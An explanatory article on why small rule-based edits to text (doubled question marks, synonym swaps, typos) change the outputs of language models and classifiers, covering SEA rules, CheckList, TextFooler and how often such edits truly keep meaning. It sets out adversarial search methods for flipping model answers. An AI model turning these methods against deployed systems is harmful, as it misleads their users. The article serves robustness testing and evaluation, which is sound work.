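# Why small rule-based edits to text change what language models answer

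## Text as model input, and what counts as a small edit

A language model takes in text and predicts the text that should follow. A text classifier assigns a label to text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Both sometimes change their output when someone edits the input without changing its meaning. Researchers call this brittleness.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, gave a question-answering model a short passage containing the answer to "How long is the Rhine?" The model correctly answered "1,230 km". When they added a second question mark, it answered "more than 1,050,000". Conference slides by Ribeiro and colleagues show that the passage gives this number as the population of Cologne, the biggest city on the river.

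Adding a second question mark is a meaning-preserving edit because readers would understand the question the same way and the correct answer stays the same. It is also rule-based, since anyone can apply the fixed procedure "replace ? with ??" to thousands of questions without reading them. The two usual explanations for why models fail on such edits are that there are very many possible text inputs and that training data cover few of them. Both are claims about quantities, so it helps to know what a model receives as input and what is being counted.

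### From words to coordinates

Neural networks compute with numbers, so text has to become a vector, or list of numbers, before a network can use it. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) lists vocabularies of 200,019 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 151,669 for the Qwen3 models. For simplicity, the arithmetic below assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each a whole word.

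The simplest way to represent tokens as numbers is one-hot encoding. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes it alongside its alternatives. Each position in the text has one coordinate for every item in the vocabulary. The item at that position gets a 1 and all the others get a 0. With a vocabulary of 50,000 items, a text of 20 words needs 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 coordinates, of which 20 are non-zero. An input vector like this, made up almost entirely of zeros, is called sparse.

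"How long is the Rhine?" fills six positions, counting the question mark. Adding a second question mark either fills a seventh position, which turns one 0 into a 1, or, if the vocabulary has a separate token for "??", switches two coordinates at the sixth. Nearly a million coordinates stay the same, but distance between one-hot vectors carries no information about meaning. Replacing "river" with either "stream" or "spoon" switches two coordinates, so the straight-line distance is √2 in both cases. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) started from this problem in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. They argued that any single change to discrete inputs such as words may drastically affect the quantity a model has to estimate, and that most observed texts differ from one another at almost every position.

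Bengio and colleagues gave each word a short list of numbers, now called an embedding, that the network learns during training. They used 30 to 100 numbers per word for vocabularies of around 17,000 words. The embeddings form a table with one row per word, and a word's one-hot vector picks out its row. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes how N words from a vocabulary of V items become a layer of N × D numbers, where D is the length of each embedding and every position uses the same table. At D = 1,000, the 20-word text shrinks from a million coordinates to 20,000, almost none of which are zero. Words with similar uses tend to end up with similar rows. For example, Bengio and colleagues say that a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also raise its estimate for "A dog was running in a room".

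This weakens one simple version of the first explanation. The network replaces the million-coordinate vector with an embedding at its first layer, so the number of coordinates alone is a poor reason to expect brittleness. But embeddings do not make text continuous. Zhang and colleagues point out that slightly changing the numbers in an embedding may produce a vector that matches no word. A person editing a sentence can only switch from one row of the embedding table to another, and the row for "??" is not guaranteed to be close to the row for "?".

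### Counting the neighbours of a text

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word text has 20 × 49,999 = 999,980 variants that differ from it in exactly one word. Most are nonsense, but the number of harmless variants is still enormous when several words can change at once. If each word had five synonyms that fit the sentence, there would be six choices at every position and 6^20 versions of the text, or about 3.7 × 10^15. That estimate is high, because synonyms rarely fit so freely and "the" has none, but if only one version in a million kept the meaning, there would still be about 3.7 billion. Running all 6^20 versions through a model at a thousand per second would take about 116,000 years.

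A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it has 3,072 coordinates. A row of a table, such as a loan applicant's record, has only a few dozen.

| Input | Coordinates | Non-zero | What a small edit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words, one-hot | 1,000,000 | 20 | switches one or two coordinates between 0 and 1 |
| The same words as embeddings | 20,000 | nearly all | replaces 1,000 numbers at once |
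| 32 × 32 colour image | 3,072 | nearly all | can shift every coordinate slightly |
| Table row | a few dozen | usually most | shifts one column |

The number of possible inputs is different from the number of coordinates, and it is smaller for text than for images. There are 50,000^20, or roughly 10^94, strings of 20 words. With 256 levels per colour value, there are 256^3,072 possible images, a number with about 7,400 digits. Text is therefore set apart by the effects of small changes to an input, not by the number of possible inputs. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when every pixel gets a shade brighter, and a viewer may not notice the change. Text has no shades between one word and the next, readers notice most edits, and an edit of any size may alter the meaning. In a table, each column has its own meaning, and a slightly higher income may properly change the right answer.

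This makes "small edit" hard to define for text. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, write the search for a damaging edit as a minimisation. Given a model f and an input x, find the altered input x′ that solves

min ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) = l, f(x′) = l′, l ≠ l′

The goal is to find the closest input that receives a different label. For images, the distance ‖x − x′‖ is easy to compute, and derivatives give the direction in which to change each pixel's value. For text, it is unclear how to define distance, and there is no direct way to take a derivative with respect to a word.

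One possible measure of an edit's size is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Changing "What is" to "What's" takes two steps and keeps the meaning, while changing "The bridge is now open" to "The bridge is not open" takes only one and reverses it. Other measures compare embeddings, for instance by the angle between two word vectors, and handle synonyms better. With any of these measures, it is still necessary to check whether the edit preserved the meaning.

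### The kinds of edit

Researchers have tried a great many edits, and most belong to one of five kinds.

- Character edits insert, delete, swap or replace letters. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, give "What is the primary lnaguage in Iceland?" and "Who is the Prime Monister of Canada?", where the wrong letter comes from a neighbouring key.
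- Word edits replace a word with a synonym, repeat it, drop it or change its form, as in "What do a barometer measure?"
- Punctuation and spacing edits double a question mark, add a space or wrap the prompt in quotation marks or blank lines.
- Format edits change the layout of a task, for example the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.
- Paraphrases reword the whole sentence, by changing its vocabulary, its grammar or both.

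*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such edits change benchmark scores. It also includes a group of edits that add material to the prompt, such as a persona or an emotional phrase.

Whether an edit preserves meaning depends partly on the task. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) distinguishes edits that keep the correct label from edits that keep the meaning, and an edit can do one without the other. Moradi and Samwald turn a question about the planet known as the "red" planet into "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?" If the task is to answer the question, the original answer is no longer correct. If the task is to sort questions by the type of thing they ask for, the label stays the same, because both versions ask for a planet. In their synonym example, "What precious stone is a form of pure carbon?" becomes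 "What valued rock is a form of pure carbon?" Each replacement is in the thesaurus, but the result is no longer quite the same question.

Romanou and colleagues accept an edit if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information that the question needs. They had a language model judge 100 items for each pairing of benchmark and edit. For the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted function words, three expert annotators also labelled 35 items per pairing. All the crucial information survived in 99.8 percent of the judged cases. This is good evidence that the questions stayed answerable, but weaker evidence that they stayed equally easy to read, since a sentence full of typos can pass the test and still be harder for a person to read.

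### Sparse vectors and sparse data

People who call text "sparse" may mean either of two unrelated things. One is that its vector is mostly zeros, like the vector with 20 ones and 999,980 zeros. This sparsity comes from the notation, and embeddings remove it. The other is that the training data contain only a small fraction of the texts someone could write. Embeddings reduce this second problem but don't remove it, and "training coverage" is a clearer name for it.

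A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000^5 five-word strings, or about 3 × 10^23. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, gives the model's training corpus as about 12.5 trillion tokens. Even if no string repeated, a corpus of that size could hold at most one in 25 billion of the possible five-word strings. The actual share is smaller because real corpora contain many repeated strings. In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, Franz and Brants (2006) released counts from about a trillion words of web text, which included 1.18 billion different five-word sequences that occurred at least 40 times.

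Nearly all of the 3 × 10^23 strings are nonsense like "seldom the of kettle the". Nobody writes them, so a model's response to them does not matter, and these ratios are less alarming than they look. Yang, Zhu and colleagues, in *N-gram Statistics in English and Chinese*, counted the distinct word strings in 100 million English web pages. There were 6.5 times as many two-word strings as single words, and 4 times as many three-word strings as two-word ones. After that, each extra word less than doubled the count. If words combined freely, each extra word would multiply the count by the size of the vocabulary. Part of the slowdown comes from finite data (a string that occurs once can have only one continuation), but the main reason is that grammar and sense rule out most combinations.

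The text people write tends to share only short strings with a model's training data. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, indexed the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, and searched it for strings from Reddit posts and scientific texts written after its collection. Only 5 percent of the two-token strings were missing from the corpus, compared with 98 percent of the ten-token strings. The longest match ending at a given point in the new text averaged 4.74 tokens. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, ran a similar search with held-out text from the Pile itself and found somewhat longer matches, with a median of six tokens. Some of the difference may arise because held-out text often shares passages with the training part, although they filtered out documents with heavy overlap.

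Almost any prompt of ordinary length is new to the model. The training data usually contains neither the unedited question nor the edited one, yet models answer most unedited questions well, so they cannot be relying on having seen the exact text. If coverage explains brittleness, it must mean having enough training texts with similar words in similar roles for the model to treat the two versions alike.

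By Zipf's law, which *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) states in its simplest form, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the thousandth most common word occurs about a thousandth as often as the most common one. In an idealised vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed the law exactly, the top hundred words would make up about 46 percent of running text, and the rarer half of the vocabulary about 6 percent. Real corpora depart from the formula, especially among the rarest words, but they too have many rare words. In the trillion words that Franz and Brants counted, according to O'Reilly's *Natural Language Corpus Data*, "the" appears 23 billion times, while "rebating" and "fnuny", apparently a misspelling of "funny", each appear 12,750 times.

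A small edit can therefore turn a common word into a rare string. Swapping two letters in "funny" produces a string about as rare as "rebating", and a tokenizer may also cut it into unfamiliar pieces. *Adam's Law* (2026) includes a theoretical argument that a model should make more errors on rare tokens, because training gives it few examples of each. This fits typos and rare synonyms well. It fits the Rhine example less obviously, since doubled question marks are not rare on the web. But they may have been rare in the questions used to train the model on its task, and a model trained on one narrow dataset is affected by how rare they are in that dataset.

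### Measuring the damage

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After an edit to every question, 6 of those 80 answers become wrong, while 4 of the 20 wrong answers happen to become right. Accuracy drops 2 points, from 80 to 78 percent. The flip rate, the share of previously correct answers that become wrong, is 6 out of 80, or 7.5 percent. The drop in accuracy understates the instability because the 4 new correct answers offset 4 of the 6 new errors. Ribeiro and colleagues counted 202 flips for the doubled question mark, a rate of 3 percent.

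Researchers who test several edits can report the average drop from the unedited score or the worst-case drop, which is the drop under the most damaging edit. Romanou and colleagues report the worst-case drop for each group of edits, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. For word-level edits such as typos and odd spacing, it was 6.49 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, both from 2025. They ran each test once, so if a model's answers vary between runs even without edits, some of the apparent sensitivity may be chance.

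Wang and colleagues define robust accuracy broadly, as accuracy on any altered set of test inputs. Research on deliberate attacks uses the term more narrowly. A search tries many allowed edits on each question separately, and the model gets credit only if its answer is still correct after the most damaging edit the search finds. With random edits, the experimenter changes the text without looking at the model. Moradi and Samwald chose random edits to imitate ordinary noise, and they regard edits found by search as worst cases that seldom arise in practice.

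The two can diverge widely. In an invented example, models A and B each answer all 100 questions correctly, and there are ten harmless rules for editing a question. With model A, each rule causes wrong answers on 6 questions, with no overlap between rules. With model B, one rule causes wrong answers on 60 questions and the other nine have no effect.

| Accuracy (percent) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
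| Unedited questions | 100 | 100 |
| One rule chosen at random | 94 | 94 |
| Worst rule for the whole set | 94 | 40 |
| Worst rule for each question (robust accuracy) | 40 | 40 |

An experimenter using random edits would correctly call model A fairly stable, and one using searched edits would correctly report that it fails on most questions. The figure of 94 applies to a user who occasionally types a stray character, and the figure of 40 to someone who wants a wrong answer and can keep trying. The middle row shows how the two models differ, which matters to anyone trying to repair them because B has one weakness and A has ten.

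The results of a search also depend on how long it runs. Suppose that each harmless edit has a 1 percent chance of breaking a given answer, independently of the others. Ten tries break it with a probability of about 10 percent, a hundred tries with 63 percent, and a thousand almost certainly. Real edits are not independent, because if one synonym doesn't break an answer, the next often won't either, so the actual probability rises more slowly. The 6^20 variants of a sentence still give a search room to find a failure even when failures are rare, but their number reveals very little about how often a random edit will break the answer.

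The doubled question mark falls between the two. It wasn't tailored to the question about the Rhine, and it can be applied to a whole dataset without checking each question. But Ribeiro and colleagues picked the rule from many candidates because it flipped many of this model's answers, so its 3 percent flip rate is probably higher than that of a harmless rule chosen at random.

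## Replacement rules that flip answers in question answering and sentiment models

The doubled question mark came from an automatic search. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted simple replacement rules that preserve the meaning of many sentences but cause wrong answers. Their program needed only a model's outputs, and they tried it on three models. BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model, finds the answer to a question in a passage. A visual question-answering model chooses between four possible answers to a question about a picture. The third, built with a simple text classifier called fastText, labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

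None of the three models resembles the language models in use today, so their flip rates can't be used to estimate how often a 2026 model fails. The method is less dated than the models, and in one case the training data were simple enough to show why a rule worked.

### Breaking a single answer

The search starts with a sentence x that the model f gets right. It looks for another sentence x′ for which

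SEA(x, x′) = 1 if x and x′ mean the same and f(x) ≠ f(x′), and 0 otherwise.

SEA stands for "semantically equivalent adversary". To check whether the meaning stayed the same, Ribeiro and colleagues used software to translate each English sentence into Portuguese and French, the "pivot" languages, and then back into English. If two English sentences share a good French translation, they probably mean much the same thing. Translating back produces many candidate paraphrases, each with a probability P(x′|x).

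These probabilities are not comparable between sentences, because all the paraphrases of a sentence have to share a total of 1. Suppose one sentence has ten equally good wordings, including its own, with a probability of 0.1 each. Another has only one good wording, its own, with a probability of 0.8, and a poor paraphrase with 0.1. The poor paraphrase is then exactly as probable as the perfect ones. Ribeiro and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

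S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

The perfect paraphrases now score 0.1/0.1 = 1, and the poor one scores 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The program treated two sentences as equivalent if S was at least 0.0008, a threshold the researchers set using crowd workers' judgements. At that threshold, a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the original and still pass. A sentence's probability is a product of many word probabilities and falls quickly with each unusual word, so the threshold is less lenient than it looks.

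In one example, the visual model answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" to "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?" and "What color is it?" It also answered "green" to "How color is tray?", which is ungrammatical and had the lowest score of the four rewordings.

Crowd workers found equivalent wordings that changed the model's answer about as often as the program did. Given ten attempts at each of 100 questions that the visual model had answered correctly, they succeeded in 34 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the program. When people chose from the program's five best candidates instead of writing their own, the figure rose to 45 percent. For sentiment, workers succeeded in 25 percent of cases on their own, the program in 26 percent, and workers choosing from the program's candidates in 33 percent. People tended to rewrite whole sentences, while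 the program changed a few characters.

### From one edit to a rule

A developer can't learn much from a thousand separate paraphrases, so the program turned them into rules. The smallest change that turns "What color is it?" into "Which color is it?" is "What → Which". Applied everywhere, that rule also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" The program therefore proposed narrower rules. Some include the neighbouring word, such as "What color → Which color". Others replace a particular word with a part-of-speech tag, a grammatical label such as NOUN. "What NOUN → Which NOUN" covers "What color", "What kind" and "What resource", but doesn't change "What is he doing?"

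The program then discarded any rule unless at least 90 percent of the sentences it produced were likely to be equivalent to the originals. From the remaining rules, it chose a small set R that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σₓ max_{r ∈ R} S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x))

Here r(x) is the sentence x after rule r. Each sentence contributes the score of the closest paraphrase that flips its answer, or zero if no rule in the set flips it. The sum is therefore larger when the rules flip many answers and keep close to the original meaning. Flipping the same answer twice adds almost nothing. For example, suppose rule A flips the answers for sentences 1 to 6, rule B for 1 to 5 and rule C for 7 to 9, all with a score of 1. The sum is 9 for A and C together but only 6 for A and B, even though B flips more answers than C.

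Finding the best set of rules is impractical when there are many candidates, so the program added one rule at a time, always choosing the one that raised the sum most. For sums of this kind, that method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the maximum. A person then reviewed the chosen rules and rejected any that changed the meaning.

### What the rules broke

| Model | Rule | Correct answers flipped (percent) |
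|---|---|---|
| Reading | ? → ?? | 3 |
| Reading | What is, Who is → What's, Who's | 1 |
| Reading | What was → So what was (and other verbs) | 2 |
| Visual | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 3.9 |
| Visual | Who is, What has → Who's, What's | 3.3 |
| Visual | color → colour | 2.2 |
| Visual | Where is, How is → Where's, How's | 2.1 |
| Sentiment | is → was | 4 |
| Sentiment | movie → film | 2 |
| Sentiment | film → movie | 1 |

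Together, the four visual rules flipped more than 10 percent of the correct answers, even though most readers would hardly notice the edits.

The rule "is → was" changes a sentence's meaning slightly. "Ray Charles was legendary" is just as positive as "Ray Charles is legendary", but the edit made the fastText sentiment model change its label to negative. Moradi and Samwald later found that tense changes also affected stronger models. When their random edits changed verb tense, sentiment accuracy fell from 92.2 to 90.1 percent for BERT and from 94.0 to 88.6 percent for RoBERTa, two widely used language models from 2018 and 2019.

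The percentages in the table also don't show how many sentences each rule can change, an objection Allen Nie (2019) reported from a Stanford reading group's discussion in a blog post for the group. If only 2.2 percent of the questions contained the word "color", a flip rate of 2.2 percent would mean that the British spelling flipped the answer to every one of them. The doubled question mark applies to practically every question, so its 3 percent is close to the chance that it breaks any given correct answer. "What is → What's" applies to far fewer questions. If it applied to a tenth of the correctly answered questions, its 1 percent would mean that it broke one in ten of those answers, compared with about 3 in 100 for the doubled question mark.

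### Experts against the search

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing to write their own rules. The experts could edit examples, try out rules and see at once how many answers flipped. Each expert submitted up to ten rules per task. They then reviewed 20 rules from the program and kept those they thought preserved the text's meaning.

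The experts' own rules flipped 3.0 percent of correct answers in visual question answering and 3.3 percent in sentiment analysis. The program's rules, limited to at most ten that each expert had accepted, flipped 14.2 and 10.9 percent. Combining both sets raised the figures only to 15.7 and 12.5 percent. Experts also reviewed the program's rules faster than they wrote their own, taking about 10 minutes instead of 17 for the visual task.

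The experts had trouble guessing where the model was weak. The result doesn't show that they are bad at paraphrasing, because the program could try far more paraphrases than a person can in 15 minutes. A developer therefore learns little from trying a few rewordings by hand and seeing no failures.

The program was much worse at judging whether a rule preserved meaning. On average, the experts accepted 8.69 of the 20 rules for visual question answering and 17.32 of the 20 for sentiment, although all of them had passed the automatic filter. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", and another turned "Where are the water bottles?" into "Where is the water bottles?" The scoring method penalised changed prepositions too little and favoured common words. Without the human review, many of the reported "bugs" would have been reasonable responses to a different or broken question.

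### Why these models failed

The researchers identified the cause of one failure. Every question in the visual model's training data began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". None began with "Which", so the model had no examples from which to learn that "Which color" and "What color" mean the same thing. The researchers suspected that the model failed on "colour" because the people who wrote the training questions mostly used American spelling, but did not check this.

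Both cases fit the explanation based on training coverage. There are too many possible questions for the training data to include every wording, and this particular edit flipped answers because "Which" questions were missing. There is less evidence that coverage explains the other rules. The researchers did not say why "What NOUN → Which NOUN" also flipped 1 percent of the reading model's answers, or why doubling the question mark flipped answers.

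The two film rules may work for a different reason. In the published examples, changing "movie" to "film" turned negative labels positive, and changing "film" to "movie" did the reverse. FastText averages the embeddings of a text's words and short phrases before it chooses a label, so a word that leans slightly towards one label can change the result in a close case. If "film" appeared more often in favourable training reviews, the model would have learned to associate it slightly with the positive label. The cause would then be misleading data rather than missing data, though nobody tested this here.

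### Retraining on edited text

Rules that flip a model's answers can also be used to create training data to repair it. Ribeiro and colleagues took the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, four for visual question answering and 16 for sentiment. They applied these rules to the training examples, added the edited copies to the original data and retrained the models. To test the repair, they applied the same rules to other examples that the model had answered correctly.

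| Error rate (percent) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visual, rule-edited questions | 12.6 | 1.4 |
| Visual, ordinary questions | 44.4 | 45.7 |
| Sentiment, rule-edited sentences | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| Sentiment, ordinary sentences | 22.1 | 21.3 |

The repair changed results on ordinary inputs no more than retraining with a different random starting point did, so it did little or no harm there. Most of the errors disappeared once the training data contained the missing wordings, which supports the explanation that gaps in the training data caused them.

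But the test used the same rules as the repair. A model trained on thousands of "Which" questions should handle new ones, so the test doesn't show whether the model would also do better on "Tell me what color the tray is". Testing that requires a larger set of edits, with some held out of the training data.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method and software package for testing language models. The 2018 program searched for edits that change a particular model's answers, whereas a tester using CheckList decides beforehand which edits should make no difference and then measures whether they do.

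An invariance test applies one type of edit to many inputs and counts how often the model's prediction changes. The software comes with ready-made edits, including contractions, swapped letters and changes of name or place. The test only compares predictions before and after the edit, so it works on unlabelled text, such as tweets to airlines. The failure rate therefore includes predictions that change from wrong to right, which the flip rate leaves out. To exclude trivial changes, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

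They tested paid sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on film reviews:

| Edit (failures in percent) | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a random link or username | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
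| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

These models are also old, and the services date from 2019. But the edits were random, not found by searching for ones that changed the answer, so the rates are closer to what an ordinary customer would have seen at the time. A company using Amazon's service could have seen a quarter of its labels change because of a link or username unrelated to the customer's mood.

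A model that calls every text positive passes every invariance test. CheckList therefore also includes edits that should move the output in a known direction, and simple examples with known answers. When the testers added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets, Google's sentiment score became noticeably more positive in 34.6 percent of cases. The three services failed on 90 to 100 percent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

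CheckList also helped people find problems they would otherwise have missed. In a two-hour study with 18 participants, those working without it found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, while those who had its list of language skills and its templates for writing examples found 6.2.

### Does the repair spread to other edits?

In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) trained BERT models on part of each of CheckList's ready-made test collections and tested them on the rest. Their score is the harmonic mean of the pass rate on the tests and performance on ordinary data, so a model has to do well on both to score well. The table shows one of their training methods, in which the model trained first on ordinary data and then on a mix of ordinary data and test examples.

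| Training data | Sentiment | Paraphrase detection | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| With examples of every test | 93.9 | 94.3 | 89.8 |
| Without the test being scored | 90.0 | 79.2 | 68.2 |
| Without its whole group of tests | 80.4 | 75.9 | 63.5 |

Training on every type of test produced gains of about 20 points. The sentiment model kept most of its gain on types of test left out of training, though some related tests are very similar. The reading model lost almost all of its gain on types left out, and when a whole group was left out, such as all the tests of negation, it did worse than with no extra training. The collections test much more than meaning-preserving edits, so these figures do not measure brittleness alone. They do suggest that retraining mainly fixes failures on the rules included in it, and that the benefit to other rules depends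 on the task.

The repair can also make a model much worse. When Luz de Araujo and Roth used only the tests in the last stage of training a reading model, its rate of exactly correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 84.6 to 3.8 percent. Some models trained this way answered with the first word of the text, a full stop or nothing at all. Such answers pass an invariance test because they stay the same whatever the edit. The 2018 repair guarded against this by continuing to train the models on the original examples and requiring correct answers to the edited ones. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on such tests with current methods.

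### Test suites in 2025 and 2026

Recent test suites still compare a model's outputs on original and edited inputs, but they include many more kinds of edit. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations that should hold between a model's outputs, drawn from 44 earlier papers, including one called "repeated question mark". The researchers tested 36 others on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all since superseded, and 18 percent of more than 560,000 comparisons broke the expected relation. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the software as a tool that developers can extend with their own rules.

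Judging whether an edit preserves meaning is still the weak point. When the three researchers checked 967 of the apparent failures by hand, only 62 percent were real. Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. For example, one misspelling rule changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", leaving a question few people could answer.

Many test suites now ask a language model to write the edits, which allows more natural changes than search and replace. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) argue in *FLUKE* that CheckList's templates limit the variety of its tests. They had GPT-4o make small changes to spelling, grammar, style and dialect, then had people check the results. Across models from BERT to GPT-5, fluent changes of grammar or style generally hurt performance more than flipped letters did. A suite made up of typos and stray punctuation can therefore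 overstate a model's robustness.

Other projects use software to check the edits. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), automatic checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 generated test questions, or 21 percent. Experts rejected 57 percent of visual rules in 2018, but the two figures are hard to compare because an automatic checker may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the edits.

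Developers also use these tests on "judges", language models that grade the output of other models. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines layout changes that should not affect a grade with changes of meaning that should reverse it. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) also run the unedited input several times to control for answers that vary between runs, a step the 2018 study did not need. When they changed only the order of the grading criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 15.9 percent of its grades, compared with 4.0 percent when the input stayed the same.

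Their results also show why invariance should not be the only goal. On a set of graded conversations, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed its grade after fewer than 3 percent of the harmless edits, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so after about 12 percent. But when an edit made an answer worse, Gemma lowered its grade only about half the time, compared with about two thirds of the time for DeepSeek. Gemma's grades were steadier partly because it was less sensitive to changes of any kind, including those a judge should notice.

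## Synonym swaps against BERT, and whether the meaning survived

The rules that Ribeiro and colleagues found make the same edit to every text. A search that handles one text at a time can pick the words that matter most in that text and try many substitutes for each. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built such a search, TextFooler, which cut BERT's accuracy on several tasks from around 90 percent to around 10. TextFooler aims to swap words only for synonyms, but people who later read the edited sentences found that many no longer meant the same thing. The drop in accuracy therefore probably overstates how badly BERT copes with rewording.

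### How TextFooler works

TextFooler needs only the model's labels and confidence scores. It deletes each word w from the text X in turn and measures how much the score F for the correct label Y falls:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If a model is 95 percent confident that "a truly wonderful film" is positive, and 60 percent confident after "wonderful" is deleted, that word scores 0.35. When a deletion changes the label, the program also adds the rise in the model's confidence in the new label. It ignores function words such as "the".

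The program starts with the highest-scoring word and collects up to 50 words with similar embeddings, which have been adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. It drops candidates that have a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. If any remaining candidates change the model's label, the program picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

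One film review complained of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and these changes reversed the label given by an older type of network.

The table shows results for BERT on film reviews, news topics and SNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

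| | Film reviews | News topics | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before (percent) | 86.0 | 94.2 | 89.4 |
| Accuracy after TextFooler | 11.5 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| Words changed (percent) | 16.7 | 22.0 | 18.5 |
| Accuracy after, words chosen at random | 68.3 | 80.8 | 59.2 |

For the last row, the program changed the same share of words but picked them at random. It still chose the most damaging substitute for each, but BERT kept most of its accuracy, so much of TextFooler's success depended on finding the few words that BERT relied on.

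### Did the edits keep the meaning?

Jin and colleagues checked their edits with human judges. In samples of 100 texts per task, the judges gave the original and edited versions the same label for 92 percent of film reviews and 85 percent of SNLI examples. The judges also rated most of the edited sentences as similar to the originals.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. They asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers thought a valid edit should reach. In one example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its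 label from positive to negative, as many readers would.

The researchers then used human ratings to find stricter settings for the filters. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. They also added a grammar checker but did not change the search.

| | IMDb reviews | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews | SNLI |
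|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original filters | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – |
| Meaning rating, strict filters | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – |
| Attack success, original filters (percent) | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
| Attack success, strict filters (percent) | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 |

The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Without it, success rates on the five datasets rose again to between 53 and 87 percent. With the strict filters in place, a more thorough search made little difference. On the short film reviews, a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates promising edits, used about 4,400 queries per text and succeeded 12.0 percent of the time, while TextFooler's search method used 27 queries and succeeded 10.6 percent of the time.

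### Why so many synonyms were wrong

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced many of the bad edits to the lists of substitutes. They examined the PWWS attack, which takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense. In "I highly recommend it", the word "recommend" means "express a good opinion of", and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". But PWWS also accepts "urge" and "advocate", which belong to a different sense of "recommend".

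PWWS replaced 26,600 words in news texts, and only 20 percent of the substitutes matched the sense of the original word. About 75 percent were synonyms for a different sense, and most of the rest were different forms of the same word. The lists that TextFooler draws on looked even worse. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, and 27 were neither synonyms, opposites nor forms of the same word. This test is harsh because it relies on WordNet, which doesn't list every acceptable substitute, and nobody rated those 27 words by hand. A wrong synonym may also leave the topic of a news story unchanged, and the model's new label is then still a mistake.

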